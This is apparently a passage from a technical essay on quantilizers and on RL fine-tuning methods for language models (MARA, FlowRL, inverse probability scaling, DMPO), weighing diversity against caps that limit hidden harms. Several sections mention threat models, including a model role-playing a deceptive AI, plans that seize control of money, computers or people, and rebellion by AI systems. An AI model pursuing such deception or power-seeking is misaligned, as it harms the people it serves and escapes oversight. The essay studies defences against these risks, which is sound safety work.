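The factor is always below 1/q, because it would equal 1/q without the 1 − q in the denominator. The policy therefore stays within the quantilizer's cap at every β, and it approaches the quantilizer as β shrinks. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, about 99.6% of the probability goes to accepted answers, as in the earlier example of ten good actions. The rest goes to rejected answers, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each rejected answer is less likely than under the base distribution.

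A KL penalty can enforce the same cap without a threshold, but it yields far fewer top outputs. For any reward between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by at most e^(1/β), which is 100 at β = 0.217. At that strength, at most about half of the outputs would come from the top 1%.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the share of accepted outputs, μ, and working out β from it. In the notation used here, the relation is

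1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] − ln[q/(1 − q)].

For q = 0.01, an acceptance rate of 90% requires a β of about 0.15.

The formula also shows why a correctness check is a poor substitute for a chosen threshold. With a correctness check, q is the base model's success rate, which varies by question. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the probability of each correct answer by more than 21,000, but the trained model still succeeds in only 2.2% of attempts. The correct answers keep their relative proportions, as they did in Dang and colleagues' bandit, but such a loose cap offers little protection.

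### What the threshold needs in practice

The base distribution has to stay fixed, because replacing the reference model with the newly trained one and recomputing the top 1% would multiply the cap, as happens in repeated rounds of BOND.

The cut-off also has to be accurate for each prompt. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers from the base model and sets the cut-off at the tenth-best score. The true share of base probability above that score will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, so the true cap could be from about 60 to 210. Setting the cut-off at the 17th-best score instead keeps the true share at 1% or more about 97% of the time. Drawing this many answers takes a lot of compute, but the developer needs to do it only during training.

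Finally, training has to reach the optimum or come close to it in the right way. Dymetman illustrates the difficulty with five answers that have base probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The first three are acceptable, so q is 0.5 and the cap is 2.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Rejected answers | Largest rise over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter | 20% | 44% | 36% | 0 | 2.0 times |
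| Leaky but well proportioned | 18.6% | 40.9% | 33.5% | 7% | 1.9 times |
| Lopsided | 5% | 5% | 88% | 2% | 4.9 times |

Of the two policies, only the leaky one stays within the cap. But once β falls below about 0.064, the lopsided policy scores higher on the training objective, because its five-percentage-point lead in accepted answers outweighs its larger KL penalty. A network that can't represent the exact filter can only approximate it, and Dymetman argues that a smaller β then makes the network concentrate on fewer and fewer of the accepted answers.

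The same trade-off exists in the running example of 1,000 actions. A policy that always takes the same one of the ten accepted actions has a KL from the base of 6.9, compared with the quantilizer's 4.6. At β = 0.1, the extra KL lowers its objective by 0.23, as much as losing 23 percentage points of acceptance would. At β = 0.001, the reduction is 0.0023, so gaining a quarter of a percentage point in acceptance would outweigh the penalty for collapsing to one action.

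One baseline in Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment on Lean proofs was close to this recipe. It used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and β = 0.1, and it raised the success rate of single attempts without much reducing the number of theorems proved within 256 attempts. GRPO without a penalty did better on single attempts, but by 16 attempts the untrained model had proved more theorems. On one theorem they examined closely, unpenalised GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. These results favour a moderate penalty.

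### Whether reverse KL is to blame

Kruszewski and colleagues think the target is sound and attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, which is the usual explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe the standard penalty as mode-seeking and argue that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL matters less than the strength of the penalty, the scale of the rewards and the base probabilities. They point out that replacing the usual penalty with a forward-KL one, KL(γ‖π), does not turn training into forward-KL distillation. It changes the optimal policy to

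π(y) = β · γ(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. They also prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target.

The effect of switching between the forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties can be hard to predict. If the answers scoring 0.90 and 0.95 are the only two, then at β = 0.005 the better one is 20 times as likely as the other under the forward-KL penalty and 22,000 times as likely under the reverse-KL penalty. In the running example, with the same graded scores as before and β = 0.1, the damaging action gets 89% of the probability under the forward-KL penalty and 23% under the reverse-KL penalty. Neither comparison shows that one direction is better, because the same β doesn't represent the same strength in both. With a yes-or-no reward,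 the optimal policy under either penalty keeps the accepted answers in their base proportions, so it stays within the cap.

The disagreement is partly about different stages of training. GX-Chen and colleagues mainly ask what a perfectly trained policy would look like, whereas Kruszewski and colleagues ask which imperfect policy training actually reaches. The Lean experiment supports the view that the divergence matters in practice, because it kept the target fixed and changed only the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues can't yet say whether the network was unable to fit the target or training led it to the wrong policy.

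An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a bad target is not the only problem. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally, provided the format was right. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred, and the rest on 2. The optimal policy keeps the base model's preference for 1, so the runs that settled on 2 can't have reached it.

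GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stated their claim more carefully in the revised version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In the revised abstract, they explain that the KL penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises. They still hold that common settings produce a concentrated target with either direction of KL.

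### A bonus for good answers that the base model seldom gives

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good answers become equally likely under the optimal policy. The trainer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer in the batch with the highest base probability. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. Each answer y above it gets

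R(z) + β · [ln γ(z) − ln γ(y)].

The second term gives an answer a bonus for being rarer than the anchor. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* cancels γ(y), so every good answer gets the same weight, γ(z) · exp(R(z)/β). For example, if the anchor has a base probability of 1% and another good answer has a base probability of 0.0001%, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to about 1.92 at β = 0.1.

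In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers almost equally often and kept to the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations, using a learned reward model, and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another policy-gradient method. They counted how many functionally different replies each model gave in ten attempts, and scored the replies with a second reward model that was not used in training.

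| Method | Score from the second reward model | Different replies out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The gain in variety is modest. Each count has a standard error of about 0.25, and a measure based on the meaning of the replies showed no improvement over GRPO. For this task, the trainer set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. This threshold rises as the model improves, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed share of the base distribution.

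MARA also made small gains in drug design, where a model proposes molecules and a simulator scores them. On the SYNTH task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But MARA's molecules covered less of chemical space, scoring 59 on a measure of coverage compared with 67 for REINVENT, so spreading probability over individual molecules doesn't necessarily produce more kinds of molecule.

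### FlowRL's learned target

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the base distribution in the target and changes how the model learns it. In its basic form, the target is γ(y) · exp(b · r(y)) / Z, where r is the reward and b corresponds to 1/β. The constant Z depends on the question and is hard to calculate, so a small second network learns to predict its logarithm. The trainer then penalises the squared difference between the logarithm of the model's probability for y and the logarithm of the target.

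Long answers made this loss unstable, because an answer's log probability is a sum over as many as 8,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the log probabilities by the answer's length L, and the loss becomes

[ln Z + (1/L) · ln π(y) − b · r(y) − (1/L) · ln γ(y)]².

(They also reweight each answer to correct for its having come from a slightly older version of the model.) Dividing by length stabilises training, but it changes the target. The loss is now zero when

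π(y)/γ(y) = exp[L · (b · r(y) − ln Z)],

so the rise in an answer's probability grows exponentially with its length. Suppose nearly all the correct answers to a question have 500 tokens and together hold 1% of the base probability. A policy with zero loss raises each of them about 100 times. A rare correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns the same reward but rises 100² = 10,000 times. The cap therefore fails even with a yes-or-no reward and perfect training.

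The target also changes during training, because FlowRL rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers. A correct answer has a rescaled reward of about 2.6 when the other seven are wrong, but about 0.4 when only one of the others is wrong.

FlowRL still did well on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with b = 15 and averaged their scores on six maths tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
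|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 32.5% |
| PPO | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| FlowRL | 48.4% | 35.6% |

The 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model scored lower than the GRPO model on AMC 2023, a school competition, with 54.5% against 64.5%. The GRPO baseline for the larger model may have been weak, since GRPO lowered that model's score on Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, from 27.0% to 19.0%. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, FlowRL raised a different 7-billion-parameter model to 37.4% on single attempts and 56.3% within 16 attempts, compared with 32.8% and 52.3% for GRPO.

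Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of the models' answers to problems from two recent competitions. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best method. The ratings covered incorrect answers as well as correct ones, so some of the difference may come from more varied mistakes.

### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the base distribution from the reward altogether. They start from the feedback Dang and colleagues found in their bandit, where the likelier of two equally good outcomes gains more. Sinha and colleagues overstate the resulting divergence when they call it exponential and inevitable. As one outcome takes over, the gap between its reward and the policy's average shrinks, so the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities eventually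 grows at most in proportion to training time. A KL penalty also changes the optimum, as it did in the bandit.

Inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of reaching that outcome. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from being sampled more often, so the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The trainer estimates the probabilities from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples reach outcome A and one reaches outcome B, the trainer multiplies A's reward by 16/12, or about 1.33, and B's by 16. To limit the noise from rare outcomes, the trainer raises any estimated probability below a set floor to that floor. A floor of 0.2 would limit B's multiplier to 5.

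An outcome here is the end result, regardless of the route to it. In one demonstration on a grid, an agent could reach one goal by 35 paths and an equally good goal by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early in training but ended up going almost only to the one with 35 paths. The corrected version kept visiting both goals, though it still settled on a few paths to each.

Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward may favor good outcomes only weakly. If ten outcomes have a reward of 1 and 990 others have a reward of 0.1, the ten good outcomes together get only about 9% of the probability. The method therefore works best when bad outcomes have a reward close to zero.

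The main test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them known. Sinha and colleagues drew the same number of samples from every trained language model and measured the share of valid answers each model found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
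| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains in a direct measure of variety among valid answers. However, the results were sensitive to settings. On the causal graphs with a floor of 0.2, recovery was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64.

FlowRL's poor results here contrast with the variety that Zhu and colleagues reported. FlowRL also collapsed to one of four equally rewarded regions in a two-dimensional grid, even though its target includes all four. A target that includes every good answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will produce them all.

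Inverse probability scaling also beat REINVENT at proposing molecules. On SYNTH, it found 7,371 molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with REINVENT's 5,695, and 1,580 above 0.85, compared with 418. But the size of the second gain depends heavily on which REINVENT result is used as the baseline. When GX-Chen and colleagues tested REINVENT with reward functions adapted from the same source, it found 1,614 molecules above 0.85.

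### Matching probabilities within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimisation), which adds a second loss to GRPO's. For each group of sampled answers, the trainer gives every answer a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α is a temperature. It calculates the model's own shares from each answer's average log probability per token, and penalises the squared differences between the two sets of shares. Answers with equal rewards in a group have equal target shares, whatever their base probabilities.

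Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to forward KL, which would make the model cover every good answer. The approximation is loose because the group includes only answers the current model has just produced, so an answer the model has stopped giving never enters the loss.

Per-token averages also hide large differences in probability between whole answers. Suppose two 500-token answers have average log probabilities of −0.2 and −0.3 per token. The trainer gives them nearly equal shares, 52.5% and 47.5%, although the first answer is e^50 (about 5 × 10^21) times as likely as the second.

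Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. They measured solution quality relative to a conventional solver's results, with invalid answers lowering the average. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4%. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0% and performance on unrelated tasks by 2.3%. The better solutions are consistent with a model that keeps exploring, but these scores don't measure how many different good solutions it can still produce.

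### Equal shares conflict with the cap

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would not make the policy a quantilizer. A quantilizer keeps accepted answers in the same relative proportions as the base distribution, whereas MARA gives every accepted answer the same probability, and inverse probability scaling gives equal probability to outcomes with equal reward.

Suppose ten accepted answers together hold 1% of the base probability. One has a base probability of one in a million, and the other nine split the rest of that 1% equally. If all ten end up with a probability of 10%, the rare answer becomes 100,000 times more likely. The table shows what happens if that answer also does a million units of damage that the proxy score does not measure. Its expected damage under the base distribution is 1 unit.

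| Division among the accepted answers | Share of the rare answer | Rise over base | Expected damage | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base proportions (quantilizer) | 0.01% | 100 times | 100 | 9.0 |
| Square root of base probability | 0.33% | 3,300 times | 3,300 | 9.1 |
| Equal shares | 10% | 100,000 times | 100,000 | 10 |

Going from base proportions to equal shares adds about one effective answer and multiplies the expected damage by 1,000. The middle row represents an entropy bonus, a milder way to add variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength η changes the base distribution γ(y) in the target to γ(y)^(β/(β+η)), which is its square root when η equals β.

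The conflict is almost unavoidable. If K accepted answers have a combined base probability of q, equal shares give each a probability of 1/K. The cap of 1/q then requires each answer's base probability to be at least q/K. Since the K base probabilities add up to q, equal shares can meet the cap only if the base probabilities are all equal.

MARA produces this result through a bonus for good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, under the usual reverse-KL penalty, this bonus is equivalent to replacing the answer's base probability with the anchor's. A good answer that the base model almost never gives is therefore penalized no more than a common one when its probability rises.

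This can be the right choice for drug discovery, where researchers want unusual molecules and test them before anyone takes them. Sinha and colleagues recommend combining broader exploration with toxicity filters and other safety checks. Unlike the quantilizer's guarantee, these filters cover only the harms their designers anticipated.

A developer who wants more variety without losing the guarantee can accept more answers than the cap requires. If the accepted answers hold 2% of the base probability and the cap is 100, keeping their base proportions multiplies each answer's probability by only 50. The developer can then double the shares of the rare answers, reduce those of the common ones, and still keep every answer within the cap.

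## Keeping the sampler instead of distilling it

A developer who skips the student and runs the quantilizer as a sampler at every use needs none of these training objectives. The sampler requires only a base model and a proxy score. For each request it draws a fresh batch of N candidates, keeps the k with the highest scores and returns one of those k at random. An action a turns up N · γ(a) times in an average batch, and each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being the one returned, so

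π(a) ≤ (N/k) · γ(a).

When keeping ten of 1,000 candidates, the cap is exactly 100. It holds even if the score ranks the candidates badly. Unlike the cap from a threshold set once from a sample, it doesn't depend on an accurate cut-off.

### What a hundred draws buy

Best-of-100 gives the same cap of 100 as drawing 1,000 candidates per request, but needs only 100 draws, which can run in parallel. A sampler with a known cut-off at the top 1% also needs 100 draws on average, but 37% of requests take more than 100, and 1% take more than about 460. The system also has to score every candidate, which can take a lot of computation if scoring means predicting the consequences of a plan.

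In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argued that this is a poor trade-off. Jermyn measured selection in bits, where each bit halves the share of the base distribution that the answer can come from. Keeping the top fraction q gives log₂(1/q) bits and takes about 1/q draws, so each extra bit doubles the number of draws. The table shows how much this raises the score if scores follow a normal distribution.

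| Fraction kept | Draws per use (also the cap) | Bits of selection | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises the average score by 0.7 standard deviations. It also takes ten times as many draws and allows ten times as much hidden harm. Jermyn expected the same computation to achieve more if developers used it to train a bigger model for longer.

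Jermyn also objected that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. The base distribution in the post is a language model prompted to describe how a good person would carry out the task. One draw from it is about as safe and as capable as a person. Selecting the best of many draws might yield the work of an excellent biologist on the best day of their career, but it might also yield text the model generates in the role of a deceptive AI posing as that biologist.

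Taylor's paper proposes targeted impact as a way to soften this trade-off. MIRI describes it as specifying a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. Jermyn could not see how the resulting algorithm differed from ordinary quantilization and asked readers for an explanation.

Prompting also weakens the guarantee, though it takes no extra draws. Carey has pointed out that a prompted language model is itself a quantilizer, with q equal to the chance that a person would have written the prompt. If that chance is one in a million, the prompt can multiply an answer's probability by up to a million, and keeping the top 1% of the answers raises the limit to 100 million. A developer can avoid this multiplication by treating the prompted model as the base distribution, but then has to trust the prompted model directly. That is hard because, as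 in Jermyn's example, a model asked to describe a good person may describe someone who only believes they are good.

### A student trained on filtered data

Jermyn's post compared the quantilizer with its own base model, not with a system that always takes the top-scoring action. One reader objected to this comparison in a reply, arguing that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The reader said nobody had proposed them to make generative models safer.

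The same reply took the expense seriously and suggested that, if safety were solved, developers could perhaps avoid it by training a student on the filtered data. The student would still have to preserve that data's proportions.

Whether distillation saves computation also depends on how often people use the system. Suppose a student needs 30,000 selected answers to learn from. At q = 0.01, collecting them takes about 3 million draws, enough for the sampler to serve 30,000 requests directly. Distillation therefore saves computation only after the student has answered roughly 30,000 requests, or more once training is included. A system that makes a few hundred important decisions a year uses less computation if it keeps the sampler.

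Another reply proposed conditioning the model on reward. If the training data record how well each attempt scored, a developer can ask the trained model for an attempt in the top 5% of past scores and get one from a single draw. The network then does the filtering itself, so the cap again depends on how well it has learned the proportions. The reply also suggested adding the model's outputs to its training data, so that the top 5% keeps improving. Like BOND's moving anchor, this would remove any fixed cap.

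The question was still unsettled in 2026. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published that June, Elliott Thornley of the research organisation Forethought and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to have diminishing marginal utility, so that they prefer a safe payment to a gamble on rebellion. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed to Taylor's paper, one of the two replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The remark applies to a distilled student, because a sampler needs no training beyond that of its base model and its score.

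The guarantee covers every possible cost function, including those nobody can write down, so there is no single loss to train on. One idea is to cover only the costs that a second network can learn. That network looks for actions that the policy takes far more often than the base distribution does, and the policy loses reward for each one the network finds. The two could train against each other. But this would limit only the excesses that the second network found. It could miss an action whose probability had risen during training from one in a billion to one in a million, because the action would hardly ever appear in a sample, even though a 1,000-fold increase is ten times over a cap of 100.

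### The case for random choice

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, defend the randomness using the example of a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a randomly picked apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected it. Picking as selectively as possible could leave only bad apples to choose from, if whatever makes an apple rotten also makes it look good. Random choice therefore lets a designer trust a class of actions without having to trust any particular action in it.

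Distance from the base distribution supports the same conclusion. A policy that always takes one action is further from the base distribution than one that samples good actions in proportion to their base probabilities. In the running example, the fixed policy raises an action's probability by a factor of up to 1,000, and the quantilizer by a factor of up to 100. If the proxy score is known to be reliable only on average under the base distribution, its errors can do less harm when the shift is smaller.

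This is why randomness helps only when the developer doesn't know how rank and harm are related. Suppose the developer knows that one of the top ten actions is the damaging one and thinks it equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. Always taking the tenth-ranked action then has an expected cost of 100, the same as the quantilizer's. The fixed rule does worse only if the damaging action has more than a one-in-ten chance of being ranked tenth. The quantilizer's random draw keeps the expected cost at 100 whatever rank the damaging action holds.

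A developer who knows the distributions of the true value and the noise can sometimes do better without randomness. If the proxy score is the sum of the two, the developer can calculate which percentile of the score has the highest expected true value and take the action at that percentile every time. With heavy-tailed noise, the best percentile can be well below the top. However, small mistakes about the distributions, especially the distribution of true value, can change the answer considerably.

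If all we know is that the score is likely to be least reliable at the extreme, a reasonable compromise can be for the sampler to discard the very top as well as the bottom. In the example, dropping the first-ranked action and drawing from the other nine reduces the expected loss from 100 to zero if the damaging action ranks first, but raises it to 111 if that action ranks anywhere else.

Demski and Garrabrant also question where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the average error under one. They warn that adjusting q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The theorem requires only that the average hidden cost of an action be finite, although a reply to Jermyn's post raised the concern that the guarantee disappears if the cost has no upper limit. An action with a cost of a billion and a base probability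 of one in a billion adds 1 to the average. But a developer can't measure that contribution by sampling, and Jermyn was sceptical that anyone has useful bounds on such costs.

Their last doubt is that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates a successor. MIRI is more hopeful, noting that building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a "good enough" threshold but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, because handing control to a maximiser can be very unlikely under a base distribution of human actions. The protection then depends on how unlikely it is. If one human plan in 100,000 delegates the task to a powerful optimiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so once in 1,000 uses. By the end of 2020, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for designing such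 agents.

### The case for explicit safety criteria

Other researchers reject plain randomisation and would have the agent choose among plans by explicit safety criteria. Jobst Heitzig, whom LessWrong lists as the author of a 2024 series on aspiration-based designs, works on agents that are given a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximise. Many plans would usually meet the target, so the agent needs a way to choose. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* contrasts the target-based approach with quantilization, which still ranks actions by a proxy utility function.

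One candidate criterion is how much power the agent would hold at each step of a plan, measured for instance by how many different situations it could bring about. Counting those situations exactly can take too much computation, so the designers have been looking for approximations that an agent could calculate step by step.

Their argument is most persuasive when the dangerous plans have something in common. Control over money, computers or people helps with almost any goal, so many of the top-ranked plans may involve seizing it. If eight of the ten best plans do, a random draw from those ten will pick one of the eight 80% of the time. A criterion that measured control would reject all eight.

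The cap still holds here, because the eight plans already had a probability of 0.8% under the base distribution. A defender of quantilizers would answer that developers should never have trusted such a distribution. If only one plan in a million involved people seizing control, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 uses. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how rare these plans are in the distributions that developers can build. A language model, for example, is trained on human text, which includes plenty of fiction about AI systems that take over.

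A safety criterion can remove a danger completely, but only if it measures that danger. The cap limits harms without eliminating them, including harms that nobody has considered. A developer can use both, provided the check comes before the ranking. In the running example, a quantilizer that takes the ten best actions that pass the check keeps its cap of 100. If the check instead rejects five of the top ten after the ranking, the cap doubles, as it does for a student that drops half of the accepted actions.

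### A quantilizer as an optimiser with a few bits

A more dismissive view is that quantilization is essentially an old idea, because a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to roughly log₂(1/q) bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so on this view quantilizers are no better.

The argument works in both directions. First, suppose an optimiser can specify its strategy in only n bits. A random string of bits matches that strategy with a probability of about one in 2ⁿ, so the strategy makes up at least about that share of all random strategies. A quantilizer that keeps a smaller share must therefore return a strategy at least as good.

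For the other direction, if the optimiser and the machine that carries out its instructions share a long numbered list of strategies drawn from the base distribution, the optimiser can choose a strategy by giving its position in the list. Nine bits are enough to identify any of the first 512 entries, which include at least one top-1% strategy 99.4% of the time. So an optimiser with nine bits can nearly always do at least as well as the worst strategy that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would accept.

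How alarming this is depends on the base distribution. The argument assumes a base of something like random strategies, and nearly all random commands to a coffee-making robot would leave it twitching on the floor. q would have to be so small to get coffee from that base that the cap would offer no protection. Suppose instead that people steer the robot by joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that keeps the best quarter of their attempts always makes coffee. It corresponds to an imitator of people plus an optimiser that can send only two bits, and two bits of pressure on ordinary human behaviour is much milder than 50 bits on noise.

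The equivalence also concerns only performance, not how harm is distributed. If the list is redrawn for each request, an optimiser with seven bits picks the best of 128 random strategies, which is best-of-128 and has a cap of 128. If the list never changes, the optimiser returns the same strategy every time, and the cap holds only on average over the lists that might have been drawn.

### One draw for 100 uses

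A fixed list raises the question of how often a quantilizer has to draw at random. Suppose a system faces the same decision 100 times, choosing each time from the 1,000 actions in the running example, with the damaging action among the top ten. The developer could draw a new action each time, or draw one action and use it all 100 times.

The expected damage per use is the same. Before the draw, each of the ten actions has a 10% chance of being the one that every use will repeat, so the expected damage on every use is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. This meets the bound, even though the resulting policy has zero entropy. Carey's exact quantilizer does the same with a whole policy, which it draws once.

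Always taking the top-scoring action looks the same from outside, since it also repeats one action. But if the damaging action ranks first, the chance of repeating it is 100% and the expected cost per use is 1,000, ten times the bound. The table compares the choices over 100 uses. Its last column assumes that the developer notices the first failure and stops the system.

| Policy | Expected damage over 100 uses | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 100 uses fail | Expected damage if the first failure stops the system |
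|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 100 | 9.5% | Negligible | 95 |
| Quantilizer, new draw for each use | 10,000 | 99.997% | Negligible | 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, one draw kept | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Top-scoring action, if it is the damaging one | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |

With a new draw for each use, about ten of the 100 uses fail, and the number is nearly always between 1 and 20. With a single draw for all 100, either none fail or all do. Which is better depends on the harm. If people could recover from 20 failures but not from more, failures would exceed that limit in about 0.1% of cases with new draws and in 10% with a single draw.

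If even one failure would be irreversible, the single draw is far safer, because new draws are almost certain to fail at some point. The single draw also does better when failures are easy to notice, since a bad action shows up on the first use. New draws also reveal the problem, but over 100 uses they almost always do so by causing real damage.

The developer has to keep whatever the single draw produces. If a team instead makes ten separate draws and deploys the one with the best proxy score, it will deploy the top-ranked action 65% of the time. If that action is the damaging one, the expected harm per use is about 650. The same would happen if the team trained ten students, each of which had settled on one action at random, and released the one that the reward model scored highest. Teams commonly pick the best of several training runs.

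The same distinction between luck and selection applies to a student that has lost all its randomness. A student that settled on an action purely by sampling luck still meets the bound on average over training runs, but one that settled on an action because it scored highest does not, even if the two have the same entropy, pass@k and output.

### Harms that depend on several uses together

The equal expected costs in the table assume that damage adds up over uses. Suppose the 100 uses are 100 trading programs, and the market crashes only if all of them make the same trade. This practically never happens under the base distribution, and it is still vanishingly unlikely if each program gets a new draw from the top ten. If one draw is kept for every program, the crash is certain, and no multiple of the base distribution's expected damage covers it.

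New draws have a weaker form of the same problem, because caps multiply when a system quantilizes each decision separately. Quantilizing the decisions together avoids this. In a simple two-round game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 each round and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. If the sampler keeps the top eighth in each round separately, both numbers are above 0.875. Only one in 64 base pairs meets that condition, so the sampler makes such pairs 64 times as likely. If it keeps the top eighth of pairs instead, the two numbers add up to at least 1.5, and such pairs become only eight times as likely. The average total is then 1.67, compared with 1.88 with separate quantilizing.

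For 100 uses, the joint version would draw 100 sequences of 100 actions each and carry out the sequence with the highest total score. This takes 10,000 draws, the same as running best-of-100 at every use, and raises the probability of any sequence, including any harmful combination of actions, by at most a factor of 100. But luck averages out over a long sequence, so the best of 100 sequences is not much better than a typical one. With independent, normally distributed scores, the average gain per use is 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 when the sampler selects at each use. The developer would also need to know all 100 tasks in advance.
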